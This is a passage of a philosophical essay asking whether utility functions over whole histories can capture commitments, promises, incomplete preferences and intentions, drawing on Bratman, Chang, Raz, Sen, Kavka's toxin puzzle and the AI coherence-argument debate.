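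Recording the toss isn't always enough, because a parent with no coin might choose at random in her head, and the history could then look exactly as if she had favoured Robbie from the start. The defender has to include her mental act in the history. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that people value how the chances are distributed, and that half a chance of the treat is worth more than half as much as the treat itself. If a chance p were worth √p to each child, for example, two half-chances would be worth about 1.41 together, against 1 for giving either child the treat outright. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to change the decision theory or to make each child's chance part of the outcome. The second option keeps expected utility, but the parent would have to evaluate gambles that nobody could offer her, such as a certainty of the outcome "Robbie gets the treat after having only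 half a chance of it".

### Promises about what could have happened

A father promises his daughter, who is on a school trip, that she will always be able to reach him. She never calls, but if he spent the afternoon in a valley without a phone signal, he still broke the promise.

Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind modal, because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. One example is the instruction to "always be *able* to return to the start state". An ordinary reward can reproduce a modal task in any single known environment, since a designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalize the rest. But they prove that no single reward can reproduce the task in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. The father could likewise list the cafés with a good signal, but the list would be wrong in the next town, or after a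 phone mast failed.

Their theorem concerns Markovian reward, but trajectory utility has the same difficulty if histories record only where the father goes and who calls. He might spend the same quiet afternoon in the same café whether the mast is working or broken. Both histories would be the same and have the same utility, although he kept his promise in only one case. The defender can add signal strength to the state. That works for this promise because we know which possibility matters. For a promise such as "I'll be there if you ever need me", the history would have to record a great many facts about things that never happened.

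Dispositions are harder to include. Suppose two friends both come to help on moving day, but one of them would have stayed at home if it had rained. If there was some chance of rain, their policies can have different expected utilities. If rain was impossible, the two policies produce the same histories with the same probabilities, so any utility function over trajectories gives them the same expected utility. Subramani and colleagues list this among the rankings that trajectory utility cannot express. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, on the grounds that a goal concerns outcomes, and a defender of trajectory utility could do the same. That assumption seems reasonable for assigning tasks to a machine, but it is less convincing for friendship, where people care about what the other person would have done.

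### Options that nobody has ranked

Under a utility function, any two histories are either equally good or one is better than the other. Suppose Mara has to choose between a career as a cellist and one as a translator in Lisbon, and can't say that either is better. If the two were equally good for her, a slightly better-paid cellist's job would be better than the job in Lisbon, and she may well deny that it is.

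Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives the example of Kay, for whom an option A1+ improves on A1 but is still not better than A2. No assignment of utilities fits this pattern, because if U(A1) = U(A2) and U(A1+) > U(A1), then U(A1+) > U(A2). Whether options can really be incommensurable remains controversial, though the entry reports wide agreement that people often treat them that way. Bowling and colleagues also distinguish having no preference from being indifferent, and note that some versions of utility theory omit the completeness axiom.

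One such version replaces the single function with several. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list utilities made of several numbers, or of intervals, among the ways to model incomplete preferences. Suppose Mara has two functions, one that gives more weight to music and another that gives more weight to living abroad.

| Career | More weight on music | More weight on living abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Cellist | 10 | 6 |
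| Cellist, slightly better paid | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Translator in Lisbon | 6 | 10 |

If she prefers one career to another only when both functions rank it higher, she prefers the better-paid cellist's job to the ordinary one and has no preference between Lisbon and either job. This fits what she says, but it gives up the claim that one utility function is enough.

The defender can reply that Mara must choose eventually, and that a single function can rank her choice highest. But that function would misdescribe her attitude to the alternatives. It would also leave out a reason for commitment. Suppose she has the better-paid cellist's job and is willing to exchange any job for one she does not consider worse. She could swap it for Lisbon, then swap Lisbon for the ordinary cellist's job, and end up paid less than when she started. Sticking to one career prevents this, even though she never thought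 that career better than Lisbon.

### Vague projects

In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and neighbouring settings feel the same to him. Each week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. At every setting one more turn looks worthwhile, because he gets the money and feels no difference. At 1,000 he is in agony, and would gladly return all the money to be back at 0. If a utility function represented all these preferences, it would have to satisfy

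U(0) < U(1) < U(2) < … < U(1,000) < U(0)

which is impossible.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012) that many ordinary aims have this structure. A vague project is not completed at any definite moment. The self-torturer's project is to live without serious pain, and no particular turn of the dial ruins it. Mara might want to become a decent cellist this year. No single skipped evening decides whether she succeeds, but she will fail if she skips them all. If her possible histories are ordered by how many evenings she skips, from none to all, no single history marks the point of failure. But a utility function that ranks the first history above the last must fall at some step between them. It therefore implies that at least one more skipped evening would leave her worse off, even after counting the pleasure of an evening off.

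A defender may accept this and reply that preferences that run in a circle are a mistake, and that the self-torturer should count the tiny increases in pain that he can't feel. Let $10,000 be worth 1 and let the pain at setting n subtract n²/600. The total, n − n²/600, is highest at n = 300, and one further turn would lower it by 1/600. Stopping at 300 is sensible, but he can't feel any difference between 300 and 301.

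Using several functions works better than using one here too. Replacing 600 with each number from 500 to 800 gives best stopping points from 250 to 400. All these functions rank setting 200 above 0 and 1,000 below it, but they differ on whether 301 is better than 300, which matches the vagueness of the project more closely. The set still doesn't represent his willingness to turn the dial at setting 600, where every function ranks another turn as worse, and it doesn't determine where he should stop.

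He could decide in advance to stop at 300 and keep to it, as Bratman's planner would. A utility function that peaks at 300 would reproduce everything he does. But it would also rank stopping at 299 or 301 below stopping at 300, although he thinks either would have been just as good.

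## If every behaviour fits, does the theory still say anything?

Defenders of trajectory utility can meet many counterexamples by recording more in the history, as they did with the parent's coin toss and the father's phone signal. Each addition lets the theory fit more behaviour, and so leaves less behaviour that would count against it. Critics conclude that once utility may depend on anything in the history, the theory is empty. Their argument runs like this:

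1. Whatever Mara does, some trajectory utility ranks it first.
2. So "Mara maximizes some trajectory utility" would be true whatever she did.
3. A statement that would be true whatever she did gives us no reason to expect one choice rather than another.
4. So it adds nothing to "Mara kept to her plan".

The statement about her plan is the more informative of the two, because it would have been false if she had taken the tutor.

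The claim that Mara maximizes her step values minus 5 for every switch rules out plenty of behaviour, including accepting. The charge of emptiness applies only to the claim that some suitable function exists. But defenders rely on that claim when they say that trajectory utility can already reproduce any commitment.

Philosophers raised this objection before AI researchers did. Adrian Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that if we count an action as maximizing utility simply because the person performed it, nobody can ever violate the theory's consistency axioms. The axioms restrict a person's preferences at a single time, so we can always explain an apparent violation as a change of preference. This is a problem for anyone interested in commitments, because commitments connect what a person does at different times. If Mara had dropped the cello, we could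 say that she broke her resolution or that her tastes changed overnight, and either description would satisfy the axioms. Piper mostly objects to the claim that utility theory covers all human action, and she does not challenge its use in market economics.

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, raises the same objection with a traveller who, like the diner swapping pizzas, pays to end up where she started. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that a person's beliefs are a second free variable. Suppose Mara thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the tutor was bad and a lesson would be worth 2 instead of 4. A lesson would then have an expected value of 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8, so she would do better to play the cello, which is worth 3, even without a plan or a switching cost.

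The theory does exclude some patterns of preference among gambles, such as the courier's, but only while the description of the outcomes stays fixed. The defender dealt with the courier by changing that description.

### Making some behaviour more likely

Much of the recent debate is about "coherence arguments". An agent with inconsistent preferences may accept a series of deals that is certain to leave it worse off, and proponents conclude from this that highly capable AI systems will probably act as if they were maximizing expected utility. Shah objected that we can't use this conclusion to predict what the systems will do. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that he is looking for logical implications when he should be looking for changes in probability. A forecast of a 90 per cent chance of rain is useful even though it is compatible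 with a dry day.

This is right but incomplete, because a learner needs some basis for the probabilities. When the tutor arrives, Mara can finish the week in four ways. A learner who considers only the four indicator utilities, and thinks them equally likely, gives each week a probability of 25 per cent. Another learner assumes that Mara loses some utility by switching, and that the loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. Switching also gains her 2, so she stays if the loss is above 2. This learner gives CCCC a probability of 80 per cent, CCPP 20 per cent and the other two weeks zero. Both learners believe that Mara maximizes a trajectory utility, but the second makes a better prediction because he has thought about what makes people stick with things.

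Grace also argues that coherence depends on what is going on inside an agent as well as on its behaviour. She imagines two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple are happy where they are. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument. Likewise, one cellist might practise for four evenings because she has decided to, and another because she is torn and can't bring herself to ring the tutor. The second is more likely to do something different next week.

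Grace expects pressure towards coherence to remove conflicts but leave an agent's aims mostly unchanged. Someone who trades red balls for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. She won't develop an unrelated passion. If Mara kept changing subjects because the cello and Portuguese each won on alternate evenings, the same pressure would give her a reason to settle on one of them, but not on the cello in particular. Grace also admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that people have remained incoherent for a very long time.

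Shah answered that assuming an agent cares about fairly simple things already assumes that it has goals. That matters for AI systems, but nobody doubts that Mara has goals. Ngo's objection is a bigger problem here. In his reply to Grace, he complains that she doesn't say what an internal preference is, and in a footnote falls back on the agent's tendency to favour certain outcomes, which is again a fact about behaviour. Bratman's account offers one answer for commitments by describing an internal state, the settled intention, and how it affects later deliberation. A defender who accepts this answer can make real predictions, but does so by representing the plan.

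### Value only at the end

John Wentworth and David Lorell think the charge of emptiness rests on a misunderstanding of coherence. In their view, coherence is about whether an agent maximizes utility over some particular kind of thing, and they prove a small theorem in which an agent can fail to do so.

In Wentworth and Lorell's set-up, time passes in steps, and the current state and the agent's action together determine the next state. Only the final state has any value. A policy is optimal if, from any state, it leads to the best final state the agent can still reach. They prove that some policies are optimal only under the trivial assignment of values, which makes all final states equally good.

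A promise shows how the proof works. On Friday a man either has or hasn't promised to help a friend the next day. In both cases he could spend Saturday helping (H) or at the beach (B), and the final state records only which he did. His policy is to help if he promised and to go to the beach if he didn't. For this policy to be optimal, the values must satisfy

V(H) ≥ V(B), because he helps after promising

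V(B) ≥ V(H), because he goes to the beach after not promising

and therefore V(H) = V(B). In longer problems, the value of an intermediate state is the value of the best final state reachable from it. If a policy chooses A over B from one state and B over A from another, A and B must be equally valuable, and so must the final states to which they lead. When a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, only the trivial assignment is left.

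The result no longer holds if earlier steps can also carry rewards. Suppose the beach is worth 5 and helping is worth 0. The man's policy becomes optimal if he also gets a reward of 6 for choosing to help after a promise. If we can choose these rewards freely, we can set them high enough to outweigh whatever comes later, and so make any policy optimal. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. A physicist can produce any field by arranging charges in the right places, but only certain fields are possible in a region with no charges.

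Applying the theorem requires knowing what the man would have done without a promise, which his actual weekend doesn't reveal. The theorem also allows no uncertainty about the current state. A version of it does hold for nearly optimal policies, with the values nearly equal instead of exactly equal.

For commitments, though, the main trouble is that the theorem excludes ordinary promise-keepers. A man who helps only because he promised counts as incoherent unless he is indifferent between helping and going to the beach. Wentworth and Lorell's own example of an incoherent policy is one that always stays in its current state when it could reach any other. Someone who sticks with whatever she has started behaves this way. The theory gets its content from the restriction that only the final state has value, and that restriction also prevents anyone from valuing a kept promise for itself.

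Ngo finds that this restriction rules out other reasonable aims too. An author might want at least one person to read her book in every one of the next thousand years, and the state of the world in the last year need not show whether anyone did. (Ngo has since lost confidence in the two definitions of coherence he used, one based on states and the other on trajectories, but he stands by the broad argument.)

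The obvious repair is to include a record of the promise in the final state. Then "helped as promised" and "helped without having promised" are different states, and the man's policy is optimal again. But if every state includes its full history, two different states can never lead to the same later one. The proof's contradiction depends on two states that do, so the theorem no longer rules out any policy.

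Valuing a record is also different from valuing what it records. Ngo borrows Shah's example of someone who wants to play a great song all the way through. They would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Similarly, someone who cares about keeping promises would not be satisfied with a false memory of having kept them.

### Utility as a common language

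Defenders can also concede that trajectory utility predicts nothing by itself and reply that it was never meant to. Latitude and longitude don't exclude any location, but they are still useful to navigators. Shah has similarly presented the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ranking Mara's 16 possible weeks by comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, while a utility function needs only 16 numbers.

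This is the most defensible of the three replies. We could compare Mara's switching cost with her finer outcomes because both were written in the same notation.

However, a common language has to be convenient as well as complete. A circle has a short equation in polar coordinates and a longer one on an ordinary grid. Similarly, "Help on Saturday unless you are ill or your friend releases you" is a short description of a policy, but the corresponding indicator utility is either an enormous list of histories or a rule that contains the same sentence. In the discussion of Grace's article, Ngo compares utility to the health points of characters in computer games, who die when their points reach zero. He grants that a similar score might help doctors decide whom to treat first, much as utilities help economists. But an engineer trying to build the artificial liver with the most health points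 would learn little about how livers work.

On this reply, trajectory utility subsumes commitments in the sense that it can represent any of them, but it doesn't explain the patterns among them. It is roughly like a map grid, which can locate every city but doesn't explain why so many are on rivers.

### How much of the past to record

Many restrictions on utility fall between letting it depend on the whole history and letting it depend only on the final state. Mara's week is small enough to count the policies each one excludes. Leaving the tutor aside, a deterministic policy has to choose C or P after each of 15 possible histories: one before the first evening, two before the second, four before the third and eight before the fourth. That makes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 policies. We can then require the utility to be a sum of scores, one for each evening, and limit what each score may depend on.

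| What an evening's score may depend on, besides that evening's choice | Policies it can make strictly best after every history |
|---|---|
| The date | 16 |
| The date and the previous evening's subject | 128 |
| The date, the previous evening's subject and the first evening's subject | 2,048 |
| The whole history so far | 32,768 |

If Mara's choice can depend only on the date, she can't stick to anything, because what she did before makes no difference. Adding the previous evening's subject lets her carry on with whatever she did last, which is how the switching cost works. But it doesn't let her return to the cello after a lapse, because a week that began CP and one that began PP look the same on the third evening. Adding the first evening's subject does let her return, and still excludes fifteen out of every sixteen policies, including returning to the original subject after one lapse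 but giving it up after two.

So the dilemma is less severe than the choice between final states and whole histories suggests. A utility function with a short memory can assign value to persistence for its own sake and still be refuted by someone's behaviour. If Mara behaved differently on the fourth evening after CCP than after CPP, no choice of numbers would make the function in the third row fit her behaviour.

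The drawback is that somebody has to decide what goes into the memory. Piper objects that restrictive conditions on preferences shrink the range of cases to which the theory applies. Bales thinks restrictions are worth having if there are good grounds for them, but notes that the theory has lost its original attraction, which was that it offered predictions from minimal assumptions. He suggests that we might expect advanced AI systems to have fairly simple utility functions. We could assume the same about people, and like Grace's reply, this would make some behaviour unlikely without excluding it. But a function's simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to state it. A function that rewards keeping promises is short if "promise" is one of the available terms, and extremely long if we must define a promise by the sounds people make.

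Bales also wonders whether the knowledge we need to choose the restrictions might be more useful than the utility model itself. In Mara's case, the first evening's subject was worth recording only because it was what she had set out to do. If she had begun the week undecided and settled on the cello on the second evening, the memory would need to record the subject she settled on instead.

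## Is keeping a commitment the same as preferring the history in which it is kept?

A utility function's memory can record "the subject Mara settled on", but that doesn't explain what it is to settle on something. On one simple view, settling on something is a preference, so Mara is committed to the cello if she prefers the histories in which she keeps playing it. Some philosophers of action accept something close to this view. Others think a commitment affects choices in a way that no preference does.

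### Choosing what one does not prefer

The economist Amartya Sen thought that people sometimes choose against their own preferences. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) criticized the assumption that people always pursue their own interests. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, trace his argument to a distinction between narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment as motives. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example of knowing that others are being tortured. If the knowledge makes you sick, your concern is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment.

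Suppose two people join a campaign against torture, one from sympathy and one from commitment. A pill that made them forget about torture would remove the distress that motivates the first person but would not address what motivates the second. The two may behave identically until someone offers them the pill.

A defender of trajectory utility can reply that "preference" need not mean personal welfare. The committed campaigner ranks the histories in which she campaigns above those in which she stays home, and that is all the theory requires. Sen answers that economists use one ranking for too many purposes. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he says the ranking is supposed to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarize what they think they should do and describe what they actually choose. If the campaigner gives up a Saturday she would have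 enjoyed, the ranking that describes her choice differs from the ranking of her welfare. A utility function fitted to her choices would be the same as one fitted to the choices of someone who campaigns for fun.

In *Rational Fools*, Sen proposed replacing the single ranking with a richer structure that includes metarankings, or rankings of rankings. Mara might rank CCPP first for enjoyment and CCCC first for sticking to her plan, and think it better to live by the second ranking. A defender of utility over trajectories could write both rankings as utility functions and add a rule for which one guides Mara. But the defender would then be conceding Sen's point that one ranking is not enough to describe her.

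Peacock (2019) argues in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that sympathy and commitment differ in the reason that motivates the choice, not in the welfare the person expects from it. If so, adding a measure of welfare to each history would not distinguish them, because a committed person may also happen to benefit.

### Reasons not to act on other reasons

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described one way a commitment differs from a strong preference. He called a reason exclusionary if it is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, Ann has to decide by midnight whether to make an investment, and she turns it down because she is too tired to trust her judgement. Her tiredness gives her a reason not to act on her own assessment of the investment, even though it doesn't make the investment any worse.

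Raz thought promises and decisions exclude reasons too, so the kind of reason against them matters as well as its strength. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend on Saturday, and keeping the promise has a weight of 10. If he simply weighs his reasons, he should go to a concert instead when the concert has a weight of 12. If the promise excludes entertainment as a reason, he should help even when the concert has a weight of 50. But the promise may not exclude his sister's accident, in which case he can still weigh the accident against helping his friend.

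A trajectory utility can reproduce this exclusion by counting the concert at full value in histories where he attends it without breaking a promise, and at zero in histories where he breaks one to attend. Someone has to work out what the promise excludes to decide which other pleasures to treat this way. The function also leaves out Raz's point that an excluded reason is still a reason, so the man can think the concert would have been wonderful and be sorry to miss it. The function treats skipping his friend's move for a wonderful concert as no better than skipping it for a dull one.

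### Can an act of will create a reason?

The more relevant question for Mara is what happened when she chose the cello. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) distinguishes promises from the "internal" commitments people make to projects and to those they love. A promise needs someone else to take it up, but a person can commit herself to learning the piano without anyone else knowing.

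Chang thinks any account of internal commitments must explain four things. A person can decide to make one. It begins at some moment and then lasts. It can be up to her, meaning that reason permits her to make it but doesn't require her to. And it explains why she has reasons afterwards that she lacked before. Chang's main example is a relationship with Harry. Once she has committed to him, she may have a reason to empty his full hospital bedpan herself, which was previously the nurses' problem.

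Chang then tests familiar mental states against these requirements. A commitment can't be a belief that the relationship is special, because two people with the same evidence could reasonably differ over whether to commit, but not over what to believe. It can't be a desire, because nobody can come to want something just by deciding to want it. People also keep commitments without any desire to, like the middle-aged man who does his morning exercises without wanting to. You can form an intention by deciding to, but she denies that an intention creates the right kind of reason. Intending to cut off your thumb at noon doesn't give you a reason to do it.

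The thumb example illustrates what philosophers call the bootstrapping problem. If intending to do something were enough to give us a reason to do it, we could justify any foolish act by first deciding to do it. An intention can still change our reasons indirectly. If someone buys a non-refundable ticket because they intend to go somewhere, their new reason to go comes from having the ticket rather than from the intention itself.

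Chang herself proposes that to commit yourself to Harry is to will that his interests be reasons for you. She compares this to stipulating the meaning of a new word. *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (Chang 2009) uses the same idea to explain why one person has most reason to teach and another to work on Wall Street. On her view, some of our reasons are given to us, and others hold because we have willed them.

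We can write something like this as a utility function. Suppose Mara hasn't yet committed herself to either subject, and her evenings have the following values:

| | She plays the cello | She studies Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| After committing to the cello | 10 | 6 |
| After committing to Portuguese | 6 | 10 |

Either commitment can lead to 10, so neither is required. Once she has made one, keeping it is better by 4. The table reproduces both her freedom to commit and the new reason that follows. But it also implies that she already preferred to keep whichever commitment she made, and that committing only put her in a position to act on that preference. Chang holds instead that the act of will makes the new consideration a reason. The table also makes the two subjects exactly equal before she commits, whereas the small-improvement argument suggests that such choices are often not ties.

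Chang may not escape the bootstrapping problem herself, since it's unclear why an act of will could create a reason if an intention can't. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, she grants that such powers seem mysterious.

She also accepts some limits. A person can't make wearing red shoes a reason to give Harry a kidney, because it doesn't count in favour of doing so. Her account is most plausible where a person's other reasons leave the choice open, as with Harry or the piano, and willing only has to tip the balance. It is much harder to believe that willing could justify cutting off a thumb.

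### Intentions as desires with beliefs

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu thinks we can explain intentions without adding anything to desires and beliefs. According to Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, a person intends something if:

1. she desires it;
2. she believes that a certain situation will arise, and that acting in a certain way would then make the thing more likely;
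3. on coming to believe that the situation had arrived, she would start to act from that desire and belief, without further practical reasoning.

The force of the motive is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the action raises the chance of satisfying it. If Mara's desire to play well has a strength of 20 and an evening's practice raises her chance of doing so by 0.2, the force is 4.

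Sinhababu uses this account to explain the features of intention that Bratman thought desires and beliefs could not explain. He thinks our tendency not to reconsider intentions needs little explanation, since we don't constantly rethink our beliefs either. We rule out options that conflict with our plans because we expect to carry those plans out. Someone who believes she will be in the library at noon won't seriously plan to be elsewhere. When such a belief is weak, we rule out alternatives less firmly, as with a woman who changes her mind several times between vodka and tequila on her way to the bar.

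Sinhababu also gives a case that he thinks Bratman's account handles less well. Susie intends to break up with Robert tonight, and knows exactly how he will plead with her. When she sees him, she changes her mind. She has learned nothing new, but the sight of him has strengthened her desire. Sinhababu argues that some intentions last longer than others because some desires are steadier.

If he is right, a commitment requires no special element, which helps those who want to treat it as a kind of preference. But his account relies on what Susie is paying attention to, what she expects to do and how vividly she pictures it, so it doesn't reduce a commitment to a ranking of histories. It also leaves a question about Mara, who did learn something new when the tutor became available. Either her desire to play the cello is stronger than her figures suggest, or expecting to play kept her from considering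 the offer.

Sinhababu also doesn't claim to show what makes an action rational. Robert Audi's account, which reduces intentions to desires and beliefs, seems to offer more. Mintoff (2022) explains in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* that, on this account, if you form an intention to mow someone's lawn, you come to want to do that more than anything else. If desires give us reasons, you now have a good reason to mow the lawn. But by the same argument, if you formed an intention to cut off your thumb, you would have a good reason to do that too. Mintoff doubts that such accounts can explain how intentions make actions rational, partly because it is still an open question whether intentions reduce to desires and beliefs.

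The question may not matter much to someone building an artificial agent. Cariani argues in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that even if intentions consist of desires and beliefs, a designer may have good reason to give them a separate role, because they function differently from other desires.

### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in which a person has an excellent reason to intend something and no apparent reason to do it. Rudy-Hiller quotes Kavka's description in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (2019). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you can keep it without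 drinking the toxin. Kavka rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or promising someone that you will drink.

Let the money be worth 100 to you and the illness −10. The last column adds a penalty of 20 for abandoning an intention.

| History | Money and illness only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| You intend to drink, and drink | 90 | 90 |
| You intend to drink, and don't | 100 | 80 |
| You don't intend to drink, and don't | 0 | 0 |

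If you care only about money and illness, the best history is the one in which you form the intention and then don't drink. But you can see tonight that drinking tomorrow would leave you 10 worse off and gain you nothing. Since you expect not to drink, it seems you can't intend to, and you end up with 0. Most philosophers think ordinary rational people are in this position.

We can't tell from an agent's utilities alone which policies are available to it. This matters because a defender can fairly reply that an agent can maximize utility only over available policies, and that intending to drink the toxin and then not drinking it isn't one of them. In an example from Alfred Mele that Rudy-Hiller discusses, Ted is under a curse that makes him drink any toxin he comes across, and he can choose only whether to drink it intentionally. He can form the intention and win the million because he is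 going to drink anyway and will have no reason to change his mind. Yet he could value money and illness exactly as you do. Rudy-Hiller concludes that the rest of us can't form the intention because we believe that nothing will motivate us to drink when the time comes.

With the penalty, drinking is worth 90 and not drinking is worth 80, so you would drink, and because you know this, you could form the intention to drink. Kavka set aside people who value steadfastness for its own sake, since they have an ordinary reason to drink. A trajectory utility can therefore represent someone who drinks and someone who doesn't, but it doesn't determine whether a person who doesn't value steadfastness for its own sake should drink.

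Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice supports drinking without the penalty. A resolute person chooses the best plan she can carry out and then carries it out, even if another action looks better when the time comes. Planning to drink and then drinking is worth 90, while making no such plan is worth 0. Piper's *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that McClennen wants the plan to be defensible both when the person makes it and when she acts on it. McClennen argues that planning saves resources she values at both times, and that sticking to a plan spares her a conflict with her earlier self. Piper thinks resolute choice can be justified even without these benefits.

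The philosopher David Gauthier reaches a similar conclusion by another test. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing*, MacIntosh (2022) presents him as arguing that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never formed the intention. Drinking the toxin passes this test because 90 is better than 0. If the toxin made you so ill that drinking it lowered the total by 120, the total would be −20 and drinking would fail the test.

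Following Gauthier's test is different from having a taste for steadfastness. Suppose a hypnotist plants the intention to drink in you and nobody pays you anything. With the penalty, drinking is worth −10 and not drinking −20, so you would drink. By Gauthier's test you should not, because drinking would leave you worse off than if you had never had the intention. Someone who follows the test and someone with the taste could therefore both drink for the million but act differently when there is no million.

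Bratman agrees that a plan can matter at the moment of action, but he thinks the agent in Kavka's toxin puzzle should not drink. He criticizes McClennen's idea of a bargain between a person's earlier and later selves, because the earlier self won't be around to respond if the later one breaks it. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) builds instead on the importance people attach to governing their own lives. On his account, when people keep to their plans, their earlier and later selves act "together", much as different people do in a shared activity.

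Suppose someone resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party. At the party, one drink seems worth 10 to her and several seem worth 12. If the value of governing her own life adds 3 to keeping the resolution, she stops at one. But if self-governance added 15 whenever anyone carried out an intention, it would also make drinking the toxin in Kavka's puzzle worthwhile, which Bratman thinks is the wrong result. He doesn't want the answer to depend on how much each person happens to care about self-governance.

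Bratman's solution is to look at how the person will feel at "plan's end". She won't regret having had only one drink at the party, but she will regret drinking the toxin, because the money was already hers and drinking only made her ill. Her plan covers these later reflections as well as the action itself, so drinking the toxin would not count as governing her life over time, and the extra 15 doesn't apply. A supporter of Gauthier might ask why she should regret part of a course of action that made her a million dollars. Bratman's answer depends on her judging the afternoon's decision separately.

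The parties can agree on every number in the "money and illness only" column and still disagree about whether to drink. The resolute person prefers the history in which she keeps the money and avoids the toxin, but she drinks anyway. A utility function could rank drinking first, but it would misstate what she wants. A utility function can also represent Bratman's view if it adds value for keeping a plan only when the person won't regret keeping it, which requires terms for plans and for later regret.

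Millgram doubts that most people care enough about self-governance for it to explain their commitments. He points out that romances and thrillers, in which people get swept away by passion or events, are popular, and that people readily rearrange their plans by mobile phone. Bratman can reply that this concern need not outweigh everything else, but the weaker it is, the fewer commitments it explains.

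### Two Maras

Two women could behave identically over the four evenings of cello for different reasons. One, the finisher, values completing what she has begun. The other, the economizer, sticks to her plans because rethinking them takes time and effort.

The finisher's attitude may be sensible. Bratman discusses Thomas Kelly's suggestion that people can reasonably want to redeem their past efforts, so that these were not in vain. Bratman thinks this can't explain willpower in general, because a person who made a resolution this morning may not have put any effort into it yet. But the finisher has already spent two evenings on the cello. If completing all four is worth an extra 4 to her, she stays, because that is more than the 2 she would gain from the tutor.

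The economizer places no value on finishing. She knows that two tutored evenings would be worth 2 more than two evenings of cello, but changing her plans might upset other arrangements. Suppose there is an even chance that the disruption would lower her utility by 5, for a net loss of 3, and an even chance that there would be no disruption. She could find out which by thinking it through, but the effort would lower her utility by 1.5.

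| What the economizer could do | Expected gain over staying |
|---|---|
| Stay with the cello | 0 |
| Switch without thinking it through | ½ × 2 − ½ × 3 = −0.5 |
| Think it through, then choose | ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Use a free, reliable comparison, then choose | ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 |

Without help, she does best to stick to her plan. Now suppose a friend who knows her arrangements offers to compare the two options reliably, with no effort on her part. She should accept, then switch to Portuguese if the comparison shows that switching would disrupt nothing else, and otherwise stay with the cello.

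The finisher doesn't need the comparison. She might listen out of curiosity, but even the best news about her arrangements would leave the tutor worth only 2 more, less than the 4 she gets from finishing. If she refuses to hear it, she isn't being irrational or avoiding the truth.

The economizer's response fits what designers of planning agents expect. Cariani quotes Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette's remark that if deliberation is extremely simple, a separate process for filtering out options may be redundant. He proposes that an agent should reconsider an intention when an incompatible option is valuable enough in a respect the agent can assess with little or no effort. The friend's offer makes the whole comparison that easy.

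Bratman's later view also allows her to switch. His example is a law student who changes from criminal law to tort law but keeps the larger plan of getting a degree. If new information gives the student conclusive reason to change, sticking with criminal law would be stubborn. Likewise, the economizer can move to Portuguese while still carrying out a larger plan to learn something in her free evenings. It would be different if she kept switching between two options she couldn't compare. Bratman's example here is Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If he decides to stay and then changes his mind, each choice may be his own, but he loses some self-governance over time.

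A utility function that ranks CCCC first describes what both women did, but it explains only the finisher's behaviour. She prefers the history in which she completes the four evenings. The economizer has no such preference. She wants whichever week is best by her other standards, and keeps to the plan because she doesn't know which week that is and finding out would take too much effort. So keeping a commitment only sometimes involves preferring the history in which it is kept.

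A richer trajectory utility can distinguish the economizer from the finisher. If histories record acts of deliberation, the economizer's function can subtract 1.5 for each one, while the finisher's adds 4 for completing the four evenings. Given the right beliefs about the arrangements, we can predict from these functions that the economizer will use the comparison and that it won't change what the finisher does. This is a success for the defender, but the economizer's function contains no term for keeping her plan. To explain why she keeps it, we also need to say what she doesn't know, how much deliberating lowers her utility, and how a plan lets her avoid deliberating.

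The defender could put the plan into her preferences by ranking every option that conflicts with it at the bottom. Roy, in *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, considers this move in a formal model of planning and objects that it "seems to betray the very motivation" for having plans. An agent with altered preferences still faces every option that Bratman's filter would have removed. The economizer also cannot work through the sums in the table each time a new offer arrives, because that would take some of the effort she is trying to save, so she has to rely on the sort of habit Bratman describes.

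## What can be learned from behaviour if utility may depend on the whole history?

We could tell the finisher from the economizer because we wrote their utility functions ourselves. Someone who wants to learn what a person cares about usually has to start from what the person does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible utility function might explain this by assigning higher utility to an apple than to an orange. But if utility may depend on the whole sequence, the indicator utility for exactly those twelve purchases explains them too. They argue that, without limits on the function's structure, we can't tell from the purchases which of the two is right.

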